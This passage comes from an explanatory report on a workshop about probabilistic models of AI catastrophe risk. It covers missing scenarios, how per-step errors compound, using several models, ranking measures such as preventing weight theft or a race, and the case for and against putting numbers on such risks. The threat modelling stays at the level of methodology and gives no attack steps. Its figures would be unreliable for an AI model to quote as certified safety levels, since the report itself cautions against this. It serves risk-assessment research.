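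Even a well-tested model can go out of date. The participants recommended recording the assumptions, evidence and confidence behind each number, and revising the model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system. Revising it on a fixed timetable could be too slow in some periods and waste effort in others.

### Missing scenarios, extra detail and several models

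A model covers only the scenarios that somebody chose to include. The workshop therefore concluded that many current models may work as lower bounds on the total risk. Murray and colleagues' networks also have no "leak" for routes outside the diagram, so an attack can't succeed by a method that the modellers didn't think of. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but it can't show that a system is safe. (It is a true lower bound only if the included scenarios aren't exaggerated, for instance because the model ignores how defenders would respond.)

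Many participants doubted that adding detail to a model was worth it when data are scarce. Suppose a modeller multiplies the probabilities of three steps, and each estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the result is typically wrong by a factor of 2. With 12 steps and errors of the same size, it is typically wrong by a factor of 4. The longer version does as well only if the typical error per step falls to a factor of about 1.22. More detail therefore helps if it makes the questions much easier to answer. Otherwise it makes the result less reliable, even though the model looks more thorough.

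The participants expected the field to need several models, partly because different questions call for different models. A regulator checking a threshold needs cautious assumptions, while someone comparing policies needs to know how each policy works. Using models with different assumptions also lets us check their results against one another. If the results agree, we can be somewhat more confident in them, and if they don't, we learn which assumptions matter.

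Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Models of AI catastrophe have no such record, so the weights would be another matter of opinion. It may be better to show the models' results side by side.

Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement about which measures work best may matter more than agreement about the total risk. The total ranges from 3.59% to 6.06% across the four networks in the table, but preventing theft leaves the most risk in all of them. A government that could afford only one of the three measures, if they cost the same, could therefore rule out preventing theft without knowing which network is right. Choosing between the other two is harder, because preventing the race is clearly better in only one network. Agreement can also be misleading, since models that omit the same cause may all give the same wrong ranking.

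### Should anyone put numbers on these risks?

These problems make a serious case against quantifying AI catastrophe at all. A probability from a network looks like one from aviation or nuclear engineering, but doesn't have the same evidence behind it. People can easily quote it without its assumptions, as in the preprint's comparison of its 12.8% with the one-in-a-million risks that governments treat as negligible. A company that wants to release a product could present a low figure from an incomplete model as proof of safety. Murray and colleagues' method can also take scarce experts up to a month of part-time work for a single model, time they could spend improving safeguards.

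The main reply is that people who avoid numbers still judge probabilities, but in words that hide their disagreements. Two advisers may both call a theft "a significant risk" when one means a 2% chance of disaster and the other means 20%. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction of a "significant" increase is hard to prove wrong, so nobody learns much from it. A government that refuses to pay 10 units for better security has also implicitly judged how much risk the security would remove.

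This reply is convincing when the model is used to find out where people disagree or what to study next, but much weaker when it is used to certify that a system is safe, because a clearly stated number can still be inaccurate. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that a model can be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another. They also think drawing the diagram is useful before anyone adds probabilities, since it brings out assumptions and gaps in the evidence.

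Modellers who do publish numbers could make them easier to challenge by giving a range and naming the assumption that affects the result most. They could write, for example, that "the risk is probably between 1% and 6%, mainly depending on how dangerous a theft is when testing has been cut". Critics would then know which estimate to question, instead of having only a single figure, such as 3.59%, to believe or dismiss.
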